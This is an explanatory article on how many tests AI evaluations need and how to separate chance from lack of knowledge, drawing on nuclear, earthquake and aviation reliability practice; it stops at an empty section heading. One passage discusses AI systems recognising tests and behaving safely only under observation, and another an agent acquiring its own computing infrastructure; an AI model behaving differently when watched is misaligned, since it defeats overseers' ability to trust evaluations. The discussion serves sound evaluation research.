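# Allocating AI evaluation effort between more testing and better models of risk

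## What a test result says about an AI system in use

AI evaluation is the practice of running an AI system on chosen tasks to learn how it will behave when people rely on it. Developers evaluate their own AI systems before release, and some government institutes and independent groups also evaluate them. They usually evaluate more than a trained neural network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts the tools, surrounding software and interfaces as parts of the AI system, because most attempts to assess risk concern the whole system. Evaluation takes money, computing time and expert attention, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running more tests and developing better reasons to believe that the tests bear on real use. Which is worth more depends on where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

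Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to handle customer refunds. The agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure, and the company is about to give it a million real ones. The agent's failure rate is the probability that it fails on one random task from a stated distribution, meaning a stated mix of easy and hard, common and unusual tasks. At 95% confidence, the clean test record is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 serious failures in the million real tasks. The true number may be zero, but a clean record would have been surprising if the failure rate were much higher than 0.3%.

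### Reading the 0.3%

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For example, an agent that fails on one task in a thousand has a 37% chance of no failures in a test of 1,000 tasks, a 37% chance of exactly one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. The agent would therefore get a perfect score more than a third of the time, even though it would fail about 1,000 times in its first million tasks.

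Variance measures how widely outcomes spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the outcomes. This agent averages one failure per test, with a standard deviation of about one failure. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. It measures how far the estimated failure rate would typically move if someone repeated the whole test with fresh tasks. Here the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure rate itself, and running four times as many tasks would halve it.

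Evaluators commonly compute the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of their observed results by the square root of the number of tasks. If an agent passes all 1,000 tasks in a test, the results have no spread, so this formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew the failure rate exactly. Evaluators can avoid this error by using a 95% confidence interval suited to rare events. The interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. For 1,000 tasks with no failures, it runs from zero to about 0.3%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tasks only about 5% of the time, and an agent with a higher failure rate would do so less often.

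The probability that the agent's failure rate is below 0.3% depends partly on what the evaluator knew before the test. The interval leaves that out, so the probability isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose the agent is either a good one that fails once in 10,000 tasks or a bad one that fails three times in 1,000. A good agent would get through the test without a failure about 90% of the time, and a bad one about 5% of the time. After a test with no failures, an evaluator who had thought the two equally likely should put the probability that the agent is bad at about 5%. An evaluator who had been 90% sure it was bad, perhaps because its predecessor was, should still put that probability at about a third. The belief before the test is called the prior, and the belief after it is called the posterior. A full prior assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates, but Bishop, Bloomfield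 and colleagues (2011) note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts struggle to supply even one or two points of it.

### What the bound takes for granted

Even the modest claim about 0.3% depends on five assumptions: the test tasks resemble the real ones; the agent behaves the same way when someone is testing it; the grader (the person or program that marks each run as a success or a failure) is right; failures are independent of one another; and the AI system does not change between the test and the last of the million tasks.

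What a test result shows about real use depends most on how closely the test tasks resemble real ones. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one distribution of tasks puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two. The failures may all occur on kinds of task that the tests almost never include. If 1% of real refund requests involve two currencies and the agent gets half of those wrong, the company will see 5,000 failures in a million tasks, more than the supposed worst case of 3,000. If no test task involves two currencies, the test would still come out clean every time. A single accuracy figure on a benchmark, a fixed public set of test tasks, can hide this gap. In *New Report*, a notice from February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)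 therefore separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A claim about deployment is broader still, because it covers whatever customers actually send.

An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses the term "stationarity assumption" for the premise that evaluation and deployment bring out the same policy, or similar enough ones. If an AI system can tell the two apart, the same clean transcripts could come from an agent that is safe everywhere or from one that is safe only under observation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs from every kind of traditional evaluation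 as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that an AI system could recognise the tests, but not how much it would change its behaviour if it did.

Graders can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited an evaluation built on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated user and the grader then inspects a database. The benchmark's scoring function ran the reference solution in that same database to determine the correct final state, and never restored the agent's version. This didn't affect the benchmark's own software, which never looked at the database again, but Chen's software read it after each session and so often credited the agent with the reference solution's work. Across 4,320 runs, the recorded success rate was 94.3% and the corrected rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each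 agent's success rate by between 24 and 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. A smaller defect would matter just as much to the refund company. If its grader misses half of all serious failures, the clean record is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%, and the earlier figure of 3,000 becomes 6,000.

Independence means that, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one task carries no information about the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls any such statistical model a postulate that an assessor cannot know for certain to hold. Independence is often doubtful in AI evaluations because test writers reword a few templates, and an agent that handles one wording will tend to handle the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 1,000 tasks are 50 templates in 20 wordings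 each, and that the agent either passes or fails every wording of a template. The evaluator then has only 50 independent results, and 50 passes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

The last assumption, that the system stays the same after testing, may be the first to fail, because developers swap the underlying language model, edit the instructions and connect new tools. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) argues that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. The paper proposes that every piece of evidence carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A small patch to a critical component would then prompt a review, while a major change would void the evidence. Nobody has yet shown that these rules improve decisions, but the problem they address is common. Testing a system on a million tasks may take months, and few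 AI agents stay the same for that long.

### The assessment model

Together these assumptions form an assessment model, which connects test results to a claim about the AI system in use. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain that a measurement and a set of assumptions jointly imply an inference, while the measurement alone implies very little. They borrow the idea from psychological testing, where an intelligence test score supports no conclusion about a job candidate until someone has argued for the steps in between. Every step has to hold, and Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to work on the weakest.

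Changing one assumption in the assessment model can greatly change what the same test results support. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that might complete a dangerous task with four milestones, such as acquiring its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all forty times. They want to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The evaluators can't tell from the results which figure to use. The calculation also assumes that the agent's success rates in deployment are no higher than its rates from the prepared starting points, which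 the test does not check.

Most published evaluations leave their assessment model unstated. NIST lists implicit assumptions among the faults in common practice and recommends that evaluators write down their statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Another limitation of the refund company's assessment model is that it stops at the failure. An assessment model that continues to the damage is called a risk model. The difference matters because a human reviewer may catch a wrong refund before any money moves, and a correct refund may still do harm if the customer is a fraudster.

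### Testing and modelling

An evaluator can spend the budget on testing or modelling. Testing means making more observations under the same assumptions, for example by running another thousand tasks from the same source with the same grader. Modelling means checking, replacing or extending those assumptions. Examples include having experts re-mark a sample of transcripts, comparing the test tasks with customer records, and replacing the assumption of independence with an estimate of how strongly failures cluster.

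Bishop and colleagues made much the same distinction for conventional software. In their example, a program survives 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a failure probability below one in a thousand at 99% confidence. If the grader is perfect and the demands mirror real operation, the only remaining doubt about that probability comes from the amount of evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much each further demand would reduce it. No such formula exists for doubt about the assumptions, which is harder to quantify and usually left to expert judgement. This difference probably shifts budgets towards testing, because an evaluator can say in advance how far another thousand tasks without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate (from 0.3% to 0.15%), but can rarely predict the effect of a month spent on the grader.

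Some experiments both add test data and check an assumption behind earlier results. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers for so many years that some worried the classifiers had been tuned to its particular test images. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 2019 a team led by Benjamin Recht rebuilt the collection using the original method and tested the old classifiers on the new photographs. Performance fell by about 11% to 14%, but the ranking of the classifiers held, so the original results were still good evidence of which classifier was better, though not of how accurate each one would be on new photographs.

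The refund company could do something similar on a small scale by running the agent, under supervision, on 100 real requests. This would add almost nothing as testing, since even 100 requests without a failure would only lower the bound from 0.30% to about 0.27%. It could be decisive for modelling, though, because it checks the assumption that the test tasks resemble the real ones. If the failure rate on real requests were 0.3%, the chance of three or more failures in 100 would be less than half a percent, so three failures would be strong grounds for giving up that assumption. A clean result would be less informative, because 100 clean requests alone are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. A pilot of this size can therefore detect a gross mismatch but will miss a moderate one.

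### Lower risk and lower uncertainty

Evaluation reduces uncertainty about the agent's risk but does not make the agent safer. Another thousand tasks completed without a failure would narrow the range of plausible failure rates without changing how often the agent fails. The risk falls only when someone acts on the results by fixing a fault, adding a safeguard, restricting the agent's permissions or cancelling the launch.

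The nuclear industry has met this distinction in practice. The software for shutting down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, so a review of the whole plant concluded that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis. Extensive operational testing later supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. The tests gave better reason to trust the software but did not make it more reliable. British safety regulation already included the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. After the licensing, a study group discussed a companion principle, that operators should also be as confident as reasonably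 practicable that they had reduced the risk to that level.

Finding a fault in testing makes harm less likely only if the developer then fixes the cause or prepares for the fault to recur. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study a developer who keeps testing until the chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure is small enough. That chance falls as testing goes on, because each kind of failure found is no longer new. But an agent that deleted a database during testing is just as likely to do it again the next day. The paper's method assumes that developers can often fix or prepare for the failures they find.

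Fixing a fault changes the AI system, which undermines the fifth assumption. Srivastava treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. If task 1,001 exposes a serious fault and the company repairs it, the earlier 1,000 clean results describe an agent that is no longer in use. The company can test again by rerunning all 1,000 tasks, or it can use modelling to work out how many of the results still count, which may take much less work if the repair touched only one tool.

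## Two kinds of uncertainty: chance and lack of knowledge

The refund company could run another thousand test tasks and learn more about how often its agent fails, but it still wouldn't know whether the agent will get the next customer's refund right. Risk specialists call uncertainty about the next outcome aleatory, from the Latin for dice, and uncertainty about the failure rate epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. Evaluators want to know how much of each kind they face, because spending can reduce only the epistemic kind.

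Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The terms are older than that paper. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1975 separated probability as the stable frequency of an event from probability as a degree of belief. Machine-learning researchers took up the terms in the 2010s. Many writers still treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the world. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, describe it as objective and irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty as subjective and reducible. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition depends instead on the modeller's options, so an uncertainty can change category when someone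 thinks of a new measurement or finds the money for it.

### Why the label depends on the model

Suppose 1% of the refund agent's requests involve two currencies, and the agent fails on half of those and no others, for an overall failure rate of 0.5%. An analyst whose assessment model contains only that overall rate has to treat every failure as chance. Adding the number of currencies to the model removes about half the variance in the outcome of a single task, because the analyst now knows that the agent will succeed on the other 99% of requests. The analyst still can't predict which two-currency requests will fail. If they fail exactly when the exchange rate has moved since the purchase, adding that to the model removes the remaining uncertainty. The agent behaves the same way throughout, so the uncertainty falls only because the analyst's model improves.

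To design a reactor or a bridge, earthquake engineers need to know how hard the ground may shake. They estimate this with ground-motion models, which predict shaking from an earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the local soil. Few regions have enough recordings to build their own model, so modellers traditionally pooled recordings from similar regions around the world. *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2021) explains that pooling relies on an "ergodic" assumption that the spread of shaking across many sites is the same as the spread at one site over many earthquakes. If the rock under a particular town amplifies every earthquake, then in the pooled model that consistent effect is included in the chance variation.

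With more instruments, modellers could estimate these repeatable effects separately for the site, the source of the earthquake and the path between them. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn (2021), in *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California*, report that earlier models with site effects alone had about 30% less aleatory variance than pooled models, and that models with all three effects had 60% to 70% less. Their own model uses 8,916 recordings of 188 earthquakes at 1,497 stations. Its aleatory standard deviation is 30% to 40% smaller than that of the pooled model they started from, which means roughly 50% to 65% less variance. More recordings would only have made a pooled model's estimate of the same wide spread more precise, so the reduction required both new data and a model that estimated these effects separately.

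At a site with no recordings, variation removed from the chance term becomes epistemic uncertainty, because the engineer knows that a local effect exists but not how large it is. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, working on a new nuclear site, stress that anyone who removes site effects from the chance term must then quantify them separately. The incentive to remove them is strong, because at the very low probabilities that matter for nuclear plants, even a small cut in the standard deviation can change the estimated hazard markedly. In California, the epistemic uncertainty is small near stations and past earthquakes and large where stations are sparse. Lavrentiadis and colleagues see this as a reason to install more instruments near critical infrastructure in the sparse areas. Lacour and Abrahamson (2025), in *Reducing Calculation Times for Seismic Hazard Using Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion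 Models*, note that the finer models can greatly lengthen the hazard calculation.

### Two systems with the same average risk

Long experience has shown that AI system A fails on 1% of tasks. AI system B is new, and the evaluator thinks it is equally likely to have a flaw that makes it fail on 2% of tasks or to have no flaw and never fail. On a single task, each system has a 1% chance of failing. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected number of failures is ten for both, but A will usually fail between 4 and 16 times, while B will fail either never or about 20 times.

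The law of total variance separates the two sources of spread. With N for the number of failures and p for the failure rate, it reads:

Var(N) = E[Var(N | p)] + Var(E[N | p])

The chance part, E[Var(N | p)], is the variance that would remain if the evaluator knew the failure rate, averaged over the rates the evaluator thinks possible. The term Var(E[N | p]) measures how much the expected number of failures varies across those rates, and it is zero if the evaluator already knows the rate.

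For n independent tasks with a known failure rate p, the variance of the failure count is n × p × (1 − p). For A over 1,000 tasks, this is 9.9, a standard deviation of about 3.1. A's rate is known, so this is its total variance. For B, the variance from chance is 0 without the flaw and 19.6 with it, an average of 9.8. B's expected count is either 0 or 20, each 10 away from the mean of 10, so lack of knowledge adds 10², or 100. B's total variance is 109.8, a standard deviation of about 10.5.

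| Tasks | Expected failures, A or B | Standard deviation, A | Standard deviation, B | Share of B's variance from not knowing the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The chance part grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the knowledge part grows with the square of that number. Someone who needs a system for one task can therefore ignore the difference between A and B. A company with a million tasks has almost no uncertainty about A's total, while nearly all of its uncertainty about B's total comes from lack of knowledge, which testing can reduce.

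Suppose the evaluator can run 200 test tasks. Running them on A would be a waste, because the evaluator already knows A's failure rate and no test can show which future tasks will go wrong. On B, a single failure would prove that the flaw exists. A flawed B would get through all 200 tasks less than 2% of the time, so a clean result would lower the probability of the flaw from 50% to about 1.7%. On average, the 200 tests would cut the knowledge part of B's variance over the next 1,000 tasks from 100 to about 3.5. The chance part would remain. If B turned out to have the flaw, the number of failures in the next 1,000 tasks would still vary around 20, with a standard deviation of more than four.

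Most AI systems lie between A and B, since an evaluator usually has some idea of the failure rate without knowing it exactly. Benchmark scores also mix the two kinds of uncertainty, because they vary with the choice of tasks and from one run to the next on the same task.

### Shared ignorance and linked failures

An evaluator who sees B fail once should raise the probability of failure on the next task from 1% to 2%, because the failure shows that B has the flaw. The outcomes of B's tasks are independent once the failure rate is known, but until then each outcome changes the probability of failure on the next task. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that analysts can miss this kind of dependence if they treat epistemic uncertainty as chance.

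The mistake matters most when many copies of a system are in use. Suppose 1,000 firms each give 1,000 tasks to a copy of the same AI system. With A, good and bad luck would largely cancel out across firms, and the total would almost certainly be within 3% of 10,000 failures. With B, the total would be either zero or about 20,000, because either every copy has the flaw or none does. Spreading the work over more firms would therefore not protect an insurer from B's flaw.

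Shared ignorance can also make a backup look more reliable than it is. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of two parallel valves in a system that fails only if neither valve opens. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, models how accidents at a plant could arise and how likely each is.) The average estimate of each valve's failure probability is 0.0015, and multiplying the two averages gives a system failure probability of about 2.3 in a million. But the engineers estimated both valves' reliability from the same records, so if those records make one valve look too reliable, they do the same for the other. Allowing for this raises the mean probability of system failure to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high, and increases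 the variance of the estimate about fiftyfold.

A company that uses one copy of B to check another would make the same mistake if it multiplied 1% by 1% to get the chance that both fail on a task. Suppose the checker misses errors at the same rate as the worker makes them, and the two fail independently once that rate is known. The chance that both fail is then either zero or 0.04%, which averages to 0.02%, double the 0.01% from multiplying. In practice it may be much higher, because identical copies tend to fail on the same tasks.

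### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

An evaluator can know that an uncertainty is epistemic without knowing whether to run more tests or rethink the assumptions. Drouin and colleagues therefore divide epistemic uncertainty into three types, and nuclear analysts handle each type differently.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a risk model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts express it as a probability distribution for each number and carry the distributions through the calculation. Ordinary data collection works well for reducing it. For the refund agent, the range from zero to 0.3% is parameter uncertainty about the failure rate.

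Model uncertainty arises when several ways of representing something are defensible and experts have not agreed on one. The guide's examples include how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling, and how digital control systems fail. Analysts usually choose one representation and check whether a credible alternative would change the answer. They could instead weight each alternative and average the results, but Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical. An evaluator of the refund agent faces model uncertainty over whether failures are independent or cluster by template. Testing more rewordings of the same templates while assuming independence would not settle this, and it would make the evaluator overconfident.

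Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, a plant's analysts may never have modelled accidents during shutdown, or may have skipped fires started by earthquakes because they lacked the resources. They can extend the model or show, with a pessimistic calculation, that the missing item would make little difference. Neither is possible for an omission nobody has noticed, so nuclear regulators rely on safety margins. Kutej and Rass classify unnoticed omissions separately, as ignorance, because an analyst can give neither probabilities nor a plausible range for them. Two-currency refunds fall under completeness uncertainty if no one at the company has thought of them. A supervised trial on real requests might reveal them, but rerunning the existing tests would not.

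Drouin and colleagues concede that no precise line separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, since changing a number can amount to a small change in the form of the model. For example, adding a term for how strongly failures cluster turns a question about which model is right into a number that evaluators can design tests to estimate.

### Disputes over the distinction

Some critics reject the division because they think all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing guidelines for earthquake hazard studies concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts this view. The panel compared two ways of modelling earthquakes in the eastern United States. One analyst treats them as striking at random across a region. Another assumes a set of hidden faults whose number, position and orientation are uncertain.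 Because so little is known about the faults, both analysts arrive at about the same average hazard, but the second reports far more epistemic uncertainty. An engineer who designs for the average gets roughly the same building from either model, but a design based on the median, or any other percentile of the epistemic distribution, depends on an arbitrary choice between two legitimate models.

The panel also used a coin to argue that the label should not affect a bet. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but a rational person would accept the same odds in both cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly argues, from within machine learning, that all probabilities are constructed and depend on a model.

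The coin argument is right when someone must bet immediately. But if the coin has already landed, a gambler could pay to look under the hand before betting, which is impossible if the coin has not been tossed. A and B differ in the same way. A buyer who cares only about the average number of failures and has to choose today should be indifferent between them. A buyer who can test first should prefer B, because testing it on 200 tasks will nearly always show whether to reject it. The panel itself held that a decision should take account of how far the average estimate might move as knowledge improves, for example because an upward revision could force the owner of a finished building into an expensive retrofit. It also thought estimates of epistemic uncertainty were useful for directing further study to where it would reduce uncertainty most cheaply.

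Another criticism is that two terms are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" (their spelling of aleatory) for at least four quantities: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and a current estimate of that remaining uncertainty. These quantities can differ widely. In simple simulations where the learner was certain to find the truth eventually, a popular formula for epistemic uncertainty gave poor estimates of how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run. It did better at estimating how much the learner would learn about its own parameters from the next observation.

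Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and the losses that could follow from it. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best action available on current beliefs, then estimate how much a given amount of new data, collected in a given way, would lower that loss. If the goal is to estimate B's failure rate and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance of the rate. Testing B on 200 varied tasks would lower that variance by about 97% on average, while testing it on 200 rewordings of one task might hardly lower it at all. The calculation uses a model to simulate data that have not yet been collected, so if the model is wrong, the forecast of what testing will achieve may be wrong too. Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on checking a model's stated uncertainty against outside evidence.

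Later experiments support their emphasis on the decision. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty on data that several people had labelled. The ranking depended on the use, and some methods that ranked best on one criterion ranked worst on another. Knowing only that a method measures "what the system doesn't know" is therefore not enough to choose it.

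*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) goes further and questions the categories themselves. It argues that they imply a goal of learning, and a way of measuring epistemic uncertainty, that do not match what machine-learning researchers do. It proposes judging forecasts by whether a sceptic with limited information could make money betting against them. Suppose a forecaster gives every refund request a 0.5% chance of failure, and that is the overall rate. A sceptic who sees only the monthly totals can't profit, but one who also sees the currencies can bet on failure whenever a request involves two. Reliability therefore depends on which sceptics the forecaster has to face. This fits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition better than the textbook one, because what counts as chance again depends on the information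 someone is prepared to use.

The remaining objection, made by Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, is that expressing ignorance as a probability can make a dangerous situation look safe. Satellite operators estimate how closely another object will pass and convert the tracking error into a probability of collision. As the tracking data get worse, this probability first rises and then falls, because the collision zone takes up a shrinking share of the possible positions. If the tracking uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the two objects, the operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% chance of a miss, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. Ratios above ten are normal. A wider spread would make a collision less likely if a faulty thruster were pushing the satellite in random directions, but poor tracking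 doesn't change the satellite's path.

Lowering the alarm threshold only partly helps. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the objects' size, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times. They trace the problem to the rule that any belief not given to "collision" must go to "no collision". They also prove that, for the continuous distributions statisticians commonly use to express beliefs about an unknown quantity, there is always some false statement that will very probably receive a high probability. The proof takes a tiny interval around the true value. The statement that the value lies outside it is false, but receives nearly all the probability because the interval is so small.

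Many of these false statements are harmless. If an agent's true failure rate were 0.2%, an evaluator might be nearly certain that it did not lie between 0.1999% and 0.2001%, but nobody would act on that. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether an affected statement matters. Bayesians also have a reply. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that the collision calculation in effect starts from a flat prior, which treats every relative position as equally plausible. If passes were spread evenly, about one in 200 of those that looked like direct hits at a ratio of ten would end in a collision, and the calculated probability would be right on average. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not help an operator who needs to catch the one pass that will end in a collision, and for whom a low probability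 based on poor data is a reason to get better data.

### Using the distinction to plan a budget

Despite these objections, the distinction is still useful as a prediction about whether more work would help. An evaluator who calls an uncertainty epistemic predicts that a feasible amount of work would reduce it, while one who calls it aleatory has decided to stop trying, which is often sensible. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, part of an engineering textbook, uses the example of measuring a river's width, and advises that at some point it is better to describe the remaining uncertainty with a probability distribution than to pay for more measurements.

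Planners don't need to fully divide the variance either. The National Academies panel thought it might be enough to try extreme but credible assumptions and consider how much work it would take to reduce each uncertainty substantially. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that structural engineers find out which inputs most affect the failure probability and collect data on those.

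The refund company could do this in an afternoon. Another thousand tasks without a failure would only halve its bound on the failure rate, but the bound would be about twenty times higher if tasks from the same template always pass or fail together. The tests also can't limit the effect of a mismatch between test tasks and real requests. The company should therefore first compare its test tasks with customer records, then check whether the agent's minor errors, or an earlier version's failures, cluster by template. If they do, the next thousand tasks should come from new templates.

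## How many tests it takes to support a claim about rare failures

Once the refund company has varied tasks that resemble real requests, it can work out how many the agent must pass to support a claim about rare failures. A modest claim takes a few hundred tests, but the strictest claims take more than anyone could run, so the company would also need another kind of evidence.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

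Let p be a failure rate that the company wants to rule out. An agent that fails at this rate passes one random task with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that such an agent would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n tests without a failure support an upper bound on p of about 3/n, which is where the 0.3% for 1,000 tests came from.

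| Failure rate claimed, at most | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one task a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 21 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 5.7 years |

Supporting a claim that failures are 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many tests, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

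These figures assume that the agent passes every test, and an agent that only just meets the claim probably won't. An agent whose true failure rate is half the claimed maximum has only a 22% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance, it must fail about 58 times less often than the claim allows. The company could give a good agent a better chance by deciding in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would then need about 47,400 tests to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Tolerating two failures would take about 63,000 tests.

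Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. The serious error is mistaking a child for an adult. To claim with 95% confidence that the software makes this error on fewer than 0.5% of under-18s, they need about 600 tests on under-18s without an error. To claim fewer than 0.2%, they need about 1,500. The paper treats these numbers as a rule of thumb because the calculation assumes that every face is equally likely to cause an error, which isn't true of real age estimators.

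Test cases can differ in difficulty without doing harm if testers draw them at random in the proportions of real use, because every draw then has the same chance of failure before the case is known. But Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use equal numbers of each age from 12 to 17. If most under-age customers who try to buy alcohol are 17, and 17-year-olds are the hardest to tell from adults, a test with no failures on that mix would make the software look better than it is.

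### Claims that testing alone cannot support

Civil aviation has long required failure rates far below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

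Littlewood and Strigini then show that, under their prior for complete ignorance, a program that has run for T hours without failing survives a further t hours with probability T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the program has an even chance of surviving a million more only if they more or less believed this before testing.

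Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Testers tend to meet the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Data on some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

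Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies, and one failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

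Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely, and it matters for AI agents. Their main figures are for software that reads new inputs ten times a second, as flight controls do. If a system acted only once a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check the same one-in-a-billion standard in 1.32 years, or in 16 days if the system acted once a month. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work per input and someone has to check every answer.

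The refund agent is closer to the exception than to a flight computer, because it handles separate requests and the company can run many copies at once. With 1,000 copies and one minute per task, the 3 million tests in the table would take about 50 hours. So although the classic arguments rule out a claim of one failure in a billion hours for software that controls something continuously, they don't rule out a claim of one failure in a million refunds.

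In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but thought that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. If the company's grader wrongly marked one good refund in 10,000 as a failure, it would raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million tests, and a person would have to examine each of them.

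They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect, and how much they know about similar systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Extrapolating from milder or more common failures could reduce the number of tests but would require further assumptions.

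### Conservative Bayesian inference

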